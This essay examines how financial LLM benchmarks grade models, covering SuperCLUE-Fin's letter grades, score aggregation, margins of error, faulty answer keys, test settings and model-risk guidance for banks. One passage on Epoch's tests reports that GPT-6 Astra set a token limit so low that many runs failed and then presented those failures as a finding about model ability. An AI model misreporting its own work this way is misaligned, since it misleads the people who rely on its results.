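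The result is also a weak hint about the missing formula. If Xu and colleagues divided by five, a D means an average below 3. If GPT-4 Turbo got 4 for meeting the request and 4 for clear language, its marks for logic and insight must then have averaged less than 2, which seems harsh for a model that got an A for reviewing companies. If they instead counted the bottom of the scale as zero, those two marks only need to average less than 2.8.

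An average can even hide a problem within a single criterion. Two models could each answer 100 compliance questions and average 4.0 for following the rules, one by getting 4 every time and the other by getting 5 on 75 answers and 1 on 25. Most banks would much prefer the first model. Reporting the share of answers marked below 3, which is 0% for the first and 25% for the second, would reveal the difference.

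### Tiers that don't match the bands

Xu and colleagues define the tiers twice, once by score and once in words. Under the verbal definition, a first-tier model needs at least an A overall and in either basic or applied capability. A second-tier model needs at least a B in both capabilities, and a third-tier model has a C or below.

GPT-4 received a B overall, a B for basic capability and a C for applied capability. Its score puts it in the second tier, but the C breaks that tier's written rule, and the overall B doesn't fit the written description of the third tier. The inconsistency matters because Xu and colleagues also use the tiers to indicate whether a model suits consumers only or businesses as well.

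### The reliability check

To check the marking, Xu and colleagues sampled 120 questions for each of four unnamed models and had reviewers sort the answers into four levels, from excellent to failing. They report reliability figures of 0.908, 0.992, 0.876 and 0.970, an average of 0.94.

They give no formula for these figures, which look like simple shares of answers on which two judgments agreed. To four decimal places, three equal 119, 130 and 127 out of 131, and the fourth equals 113 out of 129. Neither 131 nor 129 matches the stated 120 questions. If the figures are simple shares, they don't correct for agreement by chance.

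The check is also too coarse to support the grades. A band five percentage points wide covers a quarter of a point on the five-point scale, or a fifth of a point if the lowest mark counts as 0%. Two markers could agree almost perfectly by this measure, putting nearly every answer at the same level, while one consistently gave marks a quarter of a point higher. Many models would then get different letter grades from the two markers.

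### The case for letters

Despite these problems, letter grades are useful because many of the people who decide whether to buy or release a model are not specialists and need a short answer. MLCommons, an industry consortium, makes this case for *AILuminate* (2025), its benchmark of harmful responses. The benchmark gives one overall grade for yes-or-no decisions and a separate grade for each type of hazard. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (2024), which describes an earlier version, compares such grades to star ratings for car safety and traffic-light labels on food.

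A letter grade also avoids false precision. If two models score 71.2 and 71.6, a ranking puts one above the other, although the difference probably means nothing. SuperCLUE-Fin gives both an A and lists models with the same grade alphabetically.

A weakness of letter grades is that a model scoring 70.1 gets the same letter as one scoring 74.9 but a different letter from one scoring 69.9. Xu and colleagues publish only the letters, so a reader can't tell whether GLM-4's A was nearly an A+ or nearly a B. Printing the percentage beside the letter would solve this.

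Other benchmarks make their letter grades easier to check. *Evaluating LLMs in the Context of a Functional Programming Course* (2026) publishes a full conversion table. A solution at the top level, "mastery", gets 8.45 points, a "proficient" one 6.95, a "developing" one 5.45 and one that can't be graded 0. A model with 80%, 10% and 10% of its solutions in the top three levels averages 0.8 × 8.45 + 0.1 × 6.95 + 0.1 × 5.45 = 8.0, which is an A−. Readers who disagree with the table can still use it to see how different results would change the grade. If that last 10% of solutions couldn't be graded, the average would be 7.5 and the grade a B+.

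AILuminate's cut-offs are public too, but most are relative to a reference system derived from the best small open models. A model's grade depends on its share of harmful responses divided by the reference's share. If the reference gives harmful responses 2% of the time, a model with 1% or less is "very good", one between 1% and 3% is "good", one from 3% up to 6% is "fair" and anything higher is "poor". The limit for "excellent" is fixed at 0.1% harmful responses.

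Fixed cut-offs like SuperCLUE-Fin's keep the same meaning from year to year, as long as the questions and marking don't change. But they stop distinguishing between good models once all of them score above 75, as most leading models probably do today. Relative cut-offs rise as models improve, so "good" may describe quite different models from one year to another.

### Averages, ranks and separate results

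Most financial benchmarks report an average instead of a letter grade. Nie and colleagues report one average accuracy across CFinBench's 43 categories, and Guo and colleagues report a weighted average for FinEval. FinEval has 4,661 questions on academic knowledge, 1,434 on industry knowledge, 1,640 on security and 616 for agents. If the weights follow those numbers, academic questions account for 56% of the score and agent tasks for 7%, which makes the score more useful to a student than to a bank.

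*Vote'n'Rank* (2022) points out that averaging treats every task's measure as the same kind of quantity. Ten points of F1 on extracting names and ten points of accuracy on tax questions may represent very different amounts of progress. An average is also easy to raise by improving on a single task. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) calculates how many tasks a developer would have to train for specifically to reach the top of a ranking. A model two points behind on an average of 25 tasks needs 50 more points in total, and it may be able to gain them all on one or two tasks.

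One alternative is to rank the models on each task and combine the ranks. The choice can change the winner, as in this invented example:

| | Model X | Model Y |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Knowledge | 91 | 66 |
| Extraction | 61 | 66 |
| Calculation | 61 | 66 |
| Average | 71 | 66 |
| Letter under SuperCLUE-Fin's bands | A | B |
| Tasks won | 1 | 2 |
| Lowest task | 61 | 66 |

X has the higher average and letter grade, but Y scores higher on more tasks and has no result as low as X's two 61s. Y is the better choice for work that depends on reading accounts correctly.

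The way task scores are combined can change which model ranks first. *What are the best systems?* (2022) uses real models to test a method that looks for the single ranking closest to the rankings on all the separate tasks. This method often produces different winners from the plain average, and its results are less sensitive to changes in the data.

Ranks ignore the size of a lead, so a win by 0.1 points counts as much as a win by 25. A model's rank can also depend on which other models are tested. Suppose model P beats model Q on three tasks out of five, so P ranks first. A third model, R, is then added, and it comes last on the three tasks that P won and between Q and P on the other two. With two points for first place and one for second, P now has six points and Q has seven, so Q ranks first even though neither model's results have changed.

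The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule for combining rankings of three or more options can meet a short list of reasonable conditions in every case. *Beyond Arrow* (2026), named after his theorem, reviews earlier work that found a related trade-off in benchmarks between varied tasks and a stable ranking. Finance suites are varied by design, so their rankings are likely to be somewhat unstable.

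Another option is to keep the results separate. The guide from Sichuan and Chongqing has 53 test items in 13 groups, and each item has its own measure. Some measures are in seconds or gigabytes of memory, some are percentages, and others are marks from 1 to 5, including one for awareness of compliance and ethics. The instructions for analyzing results include no formula for an overall grade. Instead, evaluators are supposed to interpret the values according to the institution's needs. This approach is the most informative for a bank with a particular use in mind, but hardly anyone will use it to compare 20 models, because that would mean comparing them on all 53 measures.

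DeepFinance reports the share of rubric criteria met. This measure uses one unit throughout and avoids having to convert a five-point scale, but it is still an average.

### Ratings built from public benchmarks

Banks can also build their own summary from other people's results. *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (Hudson, 2026) describes a method from Commonwealth Bank of Australia that combines published scores on 452 benchmarks for 288 models, collected in June 2026, without running new tests. This is useful because a bank has to take a supplier through security checks and data agreements before it can test a model itself, and it can't easily do that for every candidate.

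The method first assigns each benchmark to one or more of 41 work activities, such as "Getting Information", from a US Department of Labor catalog. It then links the activities to 38 areas of banking, such as payments or "Regulations and Compliance", from an industry standard. Only 24 of the activities have a benchmark. The other 17 are mostly physical or managerial, such as driving vehicles or resolving conflicts.

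Each benchmark gets a weight:

weight = discrimination × coverage × recency

Discrimination is the spread of scores among the ten best models from the past year. Coverage is the share of the past year's models that have a score on the benchmark, and recency is higher when those models are newer. Each factor runs from 0 to 1.

The weights feed into a rating system like the one used for chess players. Within each work activity, every model starts with 1,500 points and is matched against every other model on each benchmark for which both have scores. The model with the higher score wins the match. If the two models have equal ratings and the benchmark has a weight of 1, the winner gains 16 points and the loser loses 16. A smaller weight reduces these amounts in proportion, and a win over a much higher-rated model earns more points.

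The program goes through all the matches 20 times, until the ratings settle. It then rescales them so that the average model scores 50 and a model one standard deviation above average scores 60. The average model is easy to beat, because the 288 models go back to January 2022. By default, the score for a banking area is the simple average of its activities' scores.

### How a compliance test almost vanishes

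A benchmark's weight is the product of the three factors, so one low value is enough to make it nearly irrelevant. In Hudson's example, a benchmark has 0.9 for discrimination, 0.2 for coverage and 0.3 for recency, which gives a weight of 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.054. A good test of banking rules could easily have similar values, because few developers run specialist tests on their newest models. A win on it against an equally rated model would be worth 0.9 points. A popular general test with factors of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.9 would have a weight of 0.405, and the same win would be worth 6.5 points, even though the test separates the best models less well.

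Hudson acknowledges that the formula penalizes niche tests and treats coverage as a measure of confidence rather than relevance. That is reasonable for general ability, but for compliance it means that developers largely determine what counts toward the grade by choosing what to publish.

The shortage of suitable tests may matter more here than the weights. The score for "Regulations and Compliance" is the average of four activities, and none of their benchmarks is dedicated to financial rules. The collection includes FinQA and Finance Agent, but neither counts toward these four activities. The activity with "Compliance with Standards" in its name has 46 benchmarks, including nine versions of MMLU, several tests of factual recall, and tests of finding buttons on a screen. Two of the other activities, "Monitoring Processes, Materials, or Surroundings" and "Identifying Objects, Actions, and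 Events", rely mainly on images and video, so a model could raise its compliance score by getting better at recognizing what happens in a video clip.

The discrimination factor can also hide a failure shared by all the models a bank is considering. If all the leading models do equally badly on a test, their scores hardly differ and the test loses its weight. Stock analysis in SuperCLUE-Fin, where all 11 models got a D, might have dropped out for this reason. Giving such a test little weight makes sense for choosing between models, but the bank still needs to know about the failure.

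### Stability and evidence

Hudson checked how much the weights affect the rankings by comparing the full formula with three simpler versions, one of which gave every benchmark the same weight. The rank correlation between any two versions, averaged over four banking areas including "Regulations and Compliance", was above 0.90. In IT management, the top three models were the same with or without the coverage and recency factors, but one model lower in the top ten moved four places.

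This is good evidence that the broad order doesn't depend on the exact formula. It is weaker evidence about the order of the few strong models a bank usually chooses between. The 288 models range from small ones of 2022 to the best of 2026, so almost any sensible formula would put most of them in a similar order. The average over four areas could also hide a lower figure for compliance. The check can't show that the ratings predict how well a model does banking work, because every version uses the same benchmarks and links them to banking areas in the same way.

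Fewer models have enough relevant scores in "Regulations and Compliance", "Finance" and "Models", where a bank would most want evidence, than in areas that rely on coding and general reasoning. Hudson calls the ratings in these three areas a "weak proxy signal". Many of the underlying scores also come from the models' own developers, and nobody checked them for this purpose.

Hudson states that the scores don't show whether a model meets the legal obligations of any particular country, and that they don't replace a bank's own testing or its privacy, security and legal reviews. A consistently mediocre model can have the same overall score as one that is excellent at one activity and fails at another. Hudson therefore recommends reading the separate activity scores and setting minimum levels for the critical ones. In this method, the bank uses the ratings only to make a shortlist, then chooses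 from it with a test written for the job.

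## What can move a grade when the model has not changed

A benchmark's questions are a sample of all the questions its makers could have written. With a different sample of the same kind, the same model would get a somewhat different score. For right-or-wrong items, the 95% margin of error is roughly

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the share of correct answers and n is the number of independent items. For a score of 70% on 1,000 items, the margin is about 2.8 points either way.

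SuperCLUE-Fin's middle grade bands are only five points wide. Xu and colleagues used a little over 1,000 questions. The table is based on exactly 1,000, split evenly over the six families or the 25 tasks. The last column is for a model whose true score is 72.5%, the middle of the A band.

| Grade | Items | Largest margin at 70% | Chance of a letter other than A |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Overall | 1,000 | 2.8 points | About 8% |
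| One family | 167 | 7 points | About 47% |
| One task | 40 | 14 points | About 72% |

These margins are upper limits for independent items, because right-or-wrong marking produces the widest spread and SuperCLUE-Fin gives partial marks. If the marks for single answers had a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, the margin would be 1.2 points overall, 3 for a family and 6 for a task. This kind of chance would then be unlikely to change the overall letter unless the score was near a boundary, but it could change the letter for a single task. ERNIE Bot's D in mathematical calculation is a good reason to test its arithmetic further, but a different set of 40 questions might have produced a C.

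### Two models on the same items

Comparing two models is more precise when both answer the same items, because an unusually hard set of questions lowers both scores. Suppose model A gets 72% of 1,000 items right and model B gets 70%. If each had answered a different set of items, the margin of error on the two-point difference would be about 4 points. If both answered the same items, and only A was right on 50 and only B on 30, they tied on the other 920. The margin then falls to about 1.7 points, so A's lead is probably real.

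The gain depends on how often the models fail on the same items. If A alone had been right on 150 items and B alone on 130, the margin of error would be about 3.3 points, and the same lead could easily be due to chance. A reader who sees only the two overall scores can't tell which case applies, which is a good reason to publish the mark for every item.

### Items that share a filing

The formula also assumes that items are independent, and questions about one filing usually aren't. If a model overlooks a note that all figures are in thousands, it may get every question on that filing wrong. Ten questions on each of 100 filings therefore measure a model's accuracy less precisely than one question on each of 1,000 filings.

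Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) handle this problem carefully in *Recognition Is Not Grounding*. Their benchmark, MultiFinGround, tests whether models can match figures to accounting concepts in reports by 90 companies, 30 each in English, French and Greek. For one task, they estimate the score's margin of error by drawing companies at random 2,000 times, with repeats allowed, and recalculating the score for each draw. Each company's items stay together, so the margin reflects the number of companies. For the other tasks, each item combines several companies, and the overlaps connect all the companies, so the researchers give no margins. They also treat their significance tests on those tasks as exploratory.

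The same issue arises in PolicyEngine's *PolicyBench* (2026), a test of US tax and benefit calculations that overlaps with a financial planner's work. It requires 18 outputs for each of 100 households, or 1,800 answers if every output applies to every household. On September 30, 2026, GPT-6 Sol led with 95.0% exactly right, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 with 93.7%. If the 1,800 answers were independent, the top score's margin of error would be about 1 point. If each household's answers were all right or all wrong together, the test would effectively have only 100 items, and the margin of error would be about 4.3 points. The actual margin must lie between these two, so a lead of 1.3 points is weak evidence that GPT-6 Sol is better.

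### Running the same test again

A model's answers also vary from one run to the next, because models usually generate text partly at random. Ding and colleagues generated three answers to each CNFinBench input for this reason. They also repeated a fifth of the items with reworded prompts, and the scores of six models moved by 3.6 points on average. The models' order barely changed, with a rank correlation of 0.96, but 3.6 points is most of the width of a SuperCLUE-Fin band. A fifth of a typical CNFinBench task is about 30 items, so some of the movement may be ordinary variation between runs.

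Single runs are still common. FrontierFinance, a set of 220 research questions from the company Samaya, ranks each system on one run, and Samaya's own system leads by 1.6 points. In *finance ai benchmarks are misleading*, theagenticanalyst, a former hedge fund analyst who works on a competing system, objects that this lead could be noise. The analyst reran some of the questions and saw about ten marking decisions change. Ten changes across the benchmark's 11,543 criteria would move a score by less than 0.1 points. They would matter much more if the analyst reran only a few questions, which the post doesn't make clear.

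### One setting, six points

A change in the test setup can move a score further than chance. PolicyBench normally forces a model to give its answer through a tool call, a structured message that software can read. For three Claude models, this switched off extended thinking, which is Claude's reasoning mode. PolicyEngine then reran some Claude models with the tool available but optional:

| Model | Published score | Score with the optional tool | Did the setting change its reasoning? |
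| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5 | 84.0% (20th) | 90.0% (10th) | Yes, from off to on |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 90.8% (7th) | 91.7% (6th) | No, on both times |

Opus 5 gained about one more correct answer per household. Fable 5.1 rejects forced calls, so its published score came from answers in a plain structured format, with reasoning on. Its small gain suggests that format matters much less than reasoning, though the evidence comes from only one model.

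The setting also distorts the comparison between Opus 5 and its successor, Opus 5.5. Opus 5.5 rejects forced calls too, so it was reasoning when it scored 93.7%. It leads Opus 5 by 9.7 points on the published board, but by only 3.7 points when both can reason.

PolicyEngine has left the published scores unchanged, shows the reruns beside them, and plans to make the tool optional for every model in the next version. This seems right. The 84.0% isn't wrong, since a firm whose software forces tool calls could get a similar result from Opus 5.

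Tools can also change how models rank. Vals AI tested 13 models on questions about SNAP, the US food assistance program, varying whether they had web search and whether the conversation ran to several turns. With neither, GPT 5.5 scored 49.7% and MiniMax-M3 scored 40.2%. With both, MiniMax-M3 scored 60.7% and GPT 5.5 scored 57.2%, which moved MiniMax-M3 from eighth place to third and GPT 5.5 from fourth to eighth. Web search alone raised GLM 5.1's score by 14.5 points and lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro's by 5.6.

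A developer can also change the systems between the user and the model, such as safeguards. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, describes a test in which safeguards passed some of Claude Fable 5's tasks to the older Claude Opus 4.8. The resulting score partly reflects the older model's performance, and it may change whenever Anthropic adjusts the safeguards.

### The zeros in CNFinBench

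Some very low scores in CNFinBench probably come from the setup too. One subtask has 125 items on extracting financial events and their causes, scored by F1 on the extracted text. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.0 and GPT-5 scored 0.5, while Qwen2.5-72B, a much weaker model, scored 28.9. GPT-4o scored 39.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 47.3. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the top score of all 22 models on reading financial reports, so it probably can find at least some financial events.

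Truncation is a likely cause, since a model that reasons before answering could hit the 512-token limit before it reaches the answer. But other results in the same table don't fit this explanation well. DeepSeek-R1, which also reasons at length, scored 30.8 on the event task, while DeepSeek-V3, which normally answers directly, scored 0.1. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 81.4 on numerical calculation, apparently under the same limit. Some models may have returned the events in a form that the marking program couldn't read. Reading the models' replies would show the cause.

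One such zero can change a grade. Gemini 2.5 Pro's nine printed expertise scores average 67.1, which would be a B in SuperCLUE-Fin's bands. If it had matched Qwen2.5-72B on event extraction, the average would have been 70.3, an A.

### A column printed twice

Another of those nine scores is almost certainly wrong. In CNFinBench's results table, each of the 22 models has the same score for basic financial knowledge as for reading reports, but the paper's text gives medians of 38.50 and 81.05 for the two subtasks.

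The median of the printed numbers is 81.05, so they are the report-reading scores, and the real scores for basic knowledge are missing. The printed scores are also implausible for a knowledge test, because GLM-4.5 would have scored 82.4 on basic knowledge but 2.8 on professional exams, and ICE-INTERN-full-7B would have scored 81.4 and 0.0.

If a model's true score was about 40 points lower than the printed one, an average over the nine subtasks calculated from the table would be more than four points too high. Ding and colleagues' summaries may be unaffected if they were calculated from the original data. They write that open models match closed ones on basic knowledge, which is true of the printed scores but may not be true of the real ones.

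### Wrong reference answers

Reference answers contain errors as well. Tang and colleagues, who corrected FinQA, checked other datasets in the same way. The table shows what they changed and DeepSeek-R1's lead over DeepSeek-V3 before and after the corrections.

| Dataset | Items | Answers corrected | Questions clarified | R1's lead before | R1's lead after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FinQA, BizBench version | 795 | 6.9% | 7.3% | −0.9 points | 2.0 points |
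| TAT-QA, BizBench version | 288 | 6.6% | 3.1% | 0.3 points | 2.1 points |
| FinanceMath | 200 | 7.5% | 22.5% | 12.5 points | 24.0 points |

The order of the two models reversed on FinQA, and R1's lead nearly doubled on FinanceMath, a set of problems that require financial knowledge. But Tang and colleagues changed the marking rules at the same time, so these changes can't be attributed to the corrections alone.

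Random errors in the reference answers should have little effect on rankings. If 7% of the answers are wrong and no model matches a wrong one, each model loses about 7% of its score. A model that should score 75% gets just under 70%, which lowers its grade from an A to a B, but a ten-point lead over another model shrinks only to 9.3 points. Rankings change when errors affect some models more than others, for example when only one model writes percentages in the same format as the answer key.

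Correcting errors in a benchmark can substantially change how models rank. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (2026) finds only a weak correlation between the rankings of AI agents before and after corrections to the same set of items. The task it covers, turning questions into database queries, is outside finance, and no comparably clean test seems to exist for a financial benchmark.

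### FinanceBench and its two answer files

FinanceBench has a different kind of error. Islam, Kannappan and colleagues released 150 of its questions, along with 2,400 hand-marked answers from 16 model configurations. The release gives each reference answer in two files. Tesseract Academy's *Provenance beats plausibility, but only if you scope it* (2026) compared the two versions for the 51 questions with comparable numerical answers and found that 15 differed by a factor of exactly 100. For instance, one file has "1.9%" where the other has 0.019.

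This error does not affect the original results because people marked the answers. But a program that compares plain numbers with the second file could mark correct answers such as "1.9" wrong on all 15 questions, which would lower a model's score on the public set by ten points out of 100. A model that happened to answer in decimals would not lose those points.

The page numbers are also wrong. Tesseract Academy located 187 of the cited pages in the original documents, and every one was a page later than the number given, because the count starts at zero. A test that used those numbers uncorrected would fail a search program that always found the right page.

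### Open questions have more to get wrong

Error rates can be far higher when the key is a long rubric. According to theagenticanalyst, 2.2% of the answers in FinRetrieval are wrong, and there are problems in 12% of the public questions in BigFinanceBench and 163 of the 220 keys in FrontierFinance. One question is about the volume of beer that Molson Coors sold, but 52 of the 53 essential data criteria are about net sales. Another, dated October 2025, is about debt as of the latest reported quarter, but the whole key uses figures from March.

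The auditor has a commercial interest in finding fault. As a precaution, it had two models from different companies review 73 of the disputed keys mixed with 20 that had seemed sound, without telling them which were which. Both models found problems in 67 of the 73 disputed keys and in five of the other 20. They agreed much less on how serious the problems were. GPT 5.6 Sol judged that 54 of the 73 would make a correct answer fail, while Claude Opus 5 judged that only 29 would. This is good evidence that many keys have flaws, but the 74% figure doesn't show how often a correct answer would fail.

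All 11 published systems scored lower in the categories where more of the answer keys were faulty. The faulty keys may have lowered the scores, but there are only six categories, and vague questions could also explain the pattern. A question that asks for the "top" companies in a field, for example, is hard both to answer and to write a key for.

Some questions have two defensible answers. *FinInteract* (2026) uses ambiguous questions about filings, each with an intended reading and a more obvious default reading. Marking the same outputs against the default reading instead of the intended one made models seem as much as three times as competent. These questions were written to be ambiguous, so the effect on an ordinary benchmark would be much smaller.

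### How to look for errors

The easiest way to find a wrong reference answer is to check the items on which good models disagree with it. For *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026), the researchers did this before testing 20 models. They ran some of the models, reviewed every answer that the judge had marked wrong, and corrected the reference when the human annotator had made the mistake.

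This improves the key but also biases it in the models' favor. Reviewers never look at an item where the models and the key share the same mistake, so nearly every correction raises a score. The models in the trial run may also benefit more than others, because their answers determine which items are reviewed. The method also can't give an error rate for the whole test. *MMLongBench-Doc-V2* (2026), a corrected version of a general test on long documents, acknowledges this about its own corrections. Similarly, *Program of Thoughts for Financial Reasoning* found seven faulty items among 100 wrong answers to FinQA questions, but that doesn't give an error rate for FinQA as a whole.

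A random sample avoids these problems. Qian and colleagues had two financial experts independently review a tenth of the items in each task, sampled across languages and formats. The experts corrected 1.3% of the labels in one task and 2.1% in another, and the corrections moved the leading models' scores by at most 1.4 points on the reviewed items. Those error rates are well below FinQA's, probably because the labels came from the companies' own XBRL tags. This kind of audit takes more work per error found, but a reader can use it to judge the other 90% of the test. Without one, even a large difference in scores can be impossible to interpret, as with the unexplained gap between FinIndices' splits.

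### What to print beside a grade

A reader needs five kinds of information to check a grade:

| Information | What a reader can do with it |
| --- | --- |
| **Items:** the number in each task, which ones share a filing or company, and the mark for each | Recalculate the grade and compare two models item by item |
| **Versions:** of the model, the questions, the answer key and any model judge | Decide whether two scores are comparable |
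| **Settings:** prompts, length limits, tools, reasoning mode and the share of unusable replies | Separate weak finance from a failure of format |
| **Repeats:** the number of runs and the spread between them | Judge how much of a lead could be luck in one run |
| **Margins:** for the overall score and for each task that gets its own grade | See which other letters are plausible |

Ding and colleagues update CNFinBench's datasets periodically, so scores on its website may differ from those in the paper. It can also be unclear which version of a model was tested. PolicyEngine tested one model under the alias Ox Alpha, which the developer later identified as GLM-5.3-Flash. PolicyEngine still labels the result a preview because the released model may differ from the one it tested. Changing the judge can change the marks given to the same answers.

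Qian and colleagues count an unusable reply as wrong but report how often each model gave one, so a reader can see when a low score comes from cut-off or badly formatted answers. That figure would have helped most in interpreting CNFinBench's scores of zero.

A benchmark that keeps its questions private to limit contamination can still publish the mark for each question, identified by number, so that readers can make paired comparisons.

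Repeating a test does not make up for having too few questions. Ten runs of 40 questions show how consistently a model handles those 40, but give little evidence of how it would do on others. This is why DeepFinance's margin of error for GPT-6 Astra is still about eight points either way after ten attempts at each of 21 tasks.

A grade can include the score and its margin and still be easy to read. "A (71.4%, margin 2.8 points)" is only slightly longer than "A", and a buyer can see from it that the model might be a B.

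## What a grade says about readiness for use

A grade shows only how a model did on a benchmark's questions, even if its margin of error is narrow. Xu and colleagues go further with SuperCLUE-Fin, writing that first-tier models can meet both consumer and business requirements, while second-tier models meet consumers' needs but may need improvement for business use. A bank that followed these tiers strictly would accept a model that scored 71 and reject one that scored 69.

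The evidence for the claim is thin. The reliability check in SuperCLUE-Fin measured how consistently reviewers marked answers, not how graded models perform in a firm. The written rule for the first tier also requires an A in only one of basic and applied capability, so a model could qualify for business use despite a weaker grade on the applied work. Consumer use isn't obviously the easier case, because a customer who asks a chatbot about a pension usually can't check the answer, while an analyst has some chance of noticing a wrong figure.

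For a grade to show that a system is ready for use, four things would have to hold:

- The benchmark's items resemble the firm's work.
- The firm will use the same system that took the test.
- The firm can tolerate most of the errors the system makes.
- Someone catches the errors the firm can't tolerate.

The first condition can fail even when a benchmark covers the right kind of task. Suppose a model reads 98% of typed forms correctly and 80% of scanned ones. On a benchmark where five sixths of the forms are typed, it scores 95%. At a firm where half of the forms are scans, the same model gets 89% right. If the firm processes 10,000 forms a month, it would have 1,100 errors, compared with 500 at the benchmark's accuracy.

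The second condition fails more often than buyers might expect, because a firm rarely uses a model on its own. It adds a search program, its own instructions, length limits and perhaps a filter on the replies. Each of these can change the results. Fin-RATE's scores changed when a search program chose the passages, and Claude Opus 5's PolicyBench scores changed with reasoning turned on.

### What 95% accuracy leaves behind

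An invented example shows how the other two conditions work. A bank has a model extract details from 10,000 documents a month, and the model gets 95% of them right. That leaves 500 documents with an error. Reviewers catch 90% of these, so 50 errors get through. Whether 50 is acceptable depends on what the errors cost, which accuracy doesn't record:

| The 50 errors that get through | Cost of each | Cost per month |
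| --- | --- | --- |
| Misspelled addresses | $20 | $1,000 |
| Wrong interest rates in loan records | $2,000 | $100,000 |
| 49 misspelled addresses and one payment to the wrong company | $20 and $1 million | About $1 million |

The model is 95% accurate in every row. A firm also can't count on insurance to cover the expensive cases. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* cites a report by Gallagher Re and MIT that found significant gaps in what standard policies cover, as US lawsuits related to generative AI were multiplying.

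Reviewers have to check all 10,000 documents because nobody knows in advance which 500 are wrong. At three minutes each, that takes 500 hours a month, or about three full-time jobs. At the $92 an hour implied by the Finance Agent paper, the review costs $46,000 a month, probably far more than the model does.

A more accurate model can even leave more errors after review. Suppose a second model gets 97% of the documents right, but its mistakes are harder to spot because it tends to copy a real figure from the wrong column. If reviewers catch only 60% of its 300 errors, 120 get through, compared with 50 for the first model. Nandula's tests on company filings produced hundreds of wrong answers of this kind, each with a genuine quotation attached. So a firm needs to know both how many errors a model makes and how easy they are to spot, and very few benchmarks measure the latter.

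Whether 50 errors a month is too many depends on how many the bank's staff leave without the model. If they currently leave 200, 50 would be a large improvement, provided that the new errors aren't more expensive. Most financial benchmarks don't report human performance on the same items, and those that do don't measure the error rate of a particular firm's staff.

### Do benchmark scores predict real work?

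The best recent evidence comes from outside finance. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, tested models on tasks from its own day-to-day work and graded the results by hand. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports the November 2026 round, which compared six models. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra are roughly level at the top of the group's index of benchmark results, but on Epoch's own tasks Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and Astra 65%.

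Fable's 17-point lead is large, but it comes from a small test. An earlier round had 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). If the November round had about as many, and the gap between the two models varied across tasks with a standard deviation of 20 points, the margin of error on the average gap would be about 13 points. Fable's lead would then probably be real, though it could be as small as four points.

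In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that no model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. The best models in the October round met 65% of the criteria, but Epoch would have rejected every piece of work from that round or sent it back for revision. They warn against reading 65% as two thirds of the way to automation, since the models may have met the easier criteria first.

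One of their examples would worry anyone who wants a model to run an analysis unattended. GPT-6 Astra tested other models in a pilot experiment and set the token limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities.

Hong and colleagues suggest several reasons why models do better on benchmarks than in useful work. Test makers often set the difficulty by what earlier models could do, without a human standard for comparison. They favor tasks that are easy to mark, and developers sometimes train models for the test. Financial benchmarks seem to have the same problems, judging by MultiFinBen's difficulty tiers and the many multiple-choice exams.

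But Epoch's tasks are also just one organization's work. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, tested models on 206 tasks from 11 fields, including finance and quantitative trading, and GPT-6.2 Astra came first. They built the tasks with 14 specialized partners to make them representative of each field. Different models therefore came first in two tests of realistic work published within two weeks of each other. The most likely explanation is that the tests contain different work, so a bank has good reason to distrust both as guides to its own. Rankings also differ between finance suites, as they do for GPT-6 Astra on DeepFinance and Finance Agent.

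Studies of financial advice point to a similar gap. Vals AI and NextLadder Ventures examined how general-purpose models answer people who want financial guidance, and the title of NextLadder Ventures' report summarizes the result: *Leading AI Models Still Missing Critical Details When Giving Financial Advice* (2026). An exam question supplies the relevant details, but a person asking for advice may not know which ones to mention. A model can state the correct rule about investments and still give bad advice if it doesn't first ask, as a good adviser would, whether the client has expensive debts.

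Another study, described by Randall (2026) in *AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds*, found that major models failed to answer financial questions correctly in 57% of cases. The best models score above 90% on many professional exams, so the study and the exams almost certainly test different things. Without the questions and the marking rules, a 57% failure rate is little evidence about readiness for use, and neither is a 97% exam score.

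To settle the matter, banks would need to run trials that record benchmark scores, error rates on live work and the cost of the errors. They have little reason to publish such figures, which would reveal their mistakes and methods. Supervisors may publish more. In 2025 the UK's Financial Conduct Authority began a live testing program in which firms try out AI systems with the regulator's support. If it reported error rates alongside the models' public scores, the results would test SuperCLUE-Fin's claim much better than any comparison between benchmarks.

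Epoch's experience suggests that models become ready for use one task at a time. Epoch dropped a basic charting task from its evaluation because Claude Fable 5.1 now usually produces an acceptable chart on the first try, and it has partly automated that step. The same model made a cluttered mess of a harder graphic, and a single overall grade would average the two results.

### What US supervisors ask for

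From 2011, American banks managed the risks of their models under guidance known as SR 11-7, after its number at the Federal Reserve. It concerned the risk that a bank loses money or breaks rules because a model is wrong or because someone misuses it. On April 17, 2026, three federal agencies replaced it. The new guidance, according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), keeps the main subjects: developing and testing a model, validating it independently of its developers, monitoring its results, and deciding who is responsible for it. (The OCC, or Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, supervises national banks.)

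The new guidance is less strict. It sets no enforceable standards, and the agencies expect it to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The OCC says that a bank will not face supervisory criticism for failing to follow it. But the FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) says that non-compliance "alone" will not lead to criticism, which presumably leaves examiners free to object to the underlying weakness.

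More importantly for language models, the guidance excludes generative AI and agents on the grounds that they are new and changing quickly. If a language model reads an applicant's payslips and passes an income figure to a conventional credit-scoring model, the guidance covers the scoring model but apparently not the language model, even though an error in the income figure would directly affect the score.

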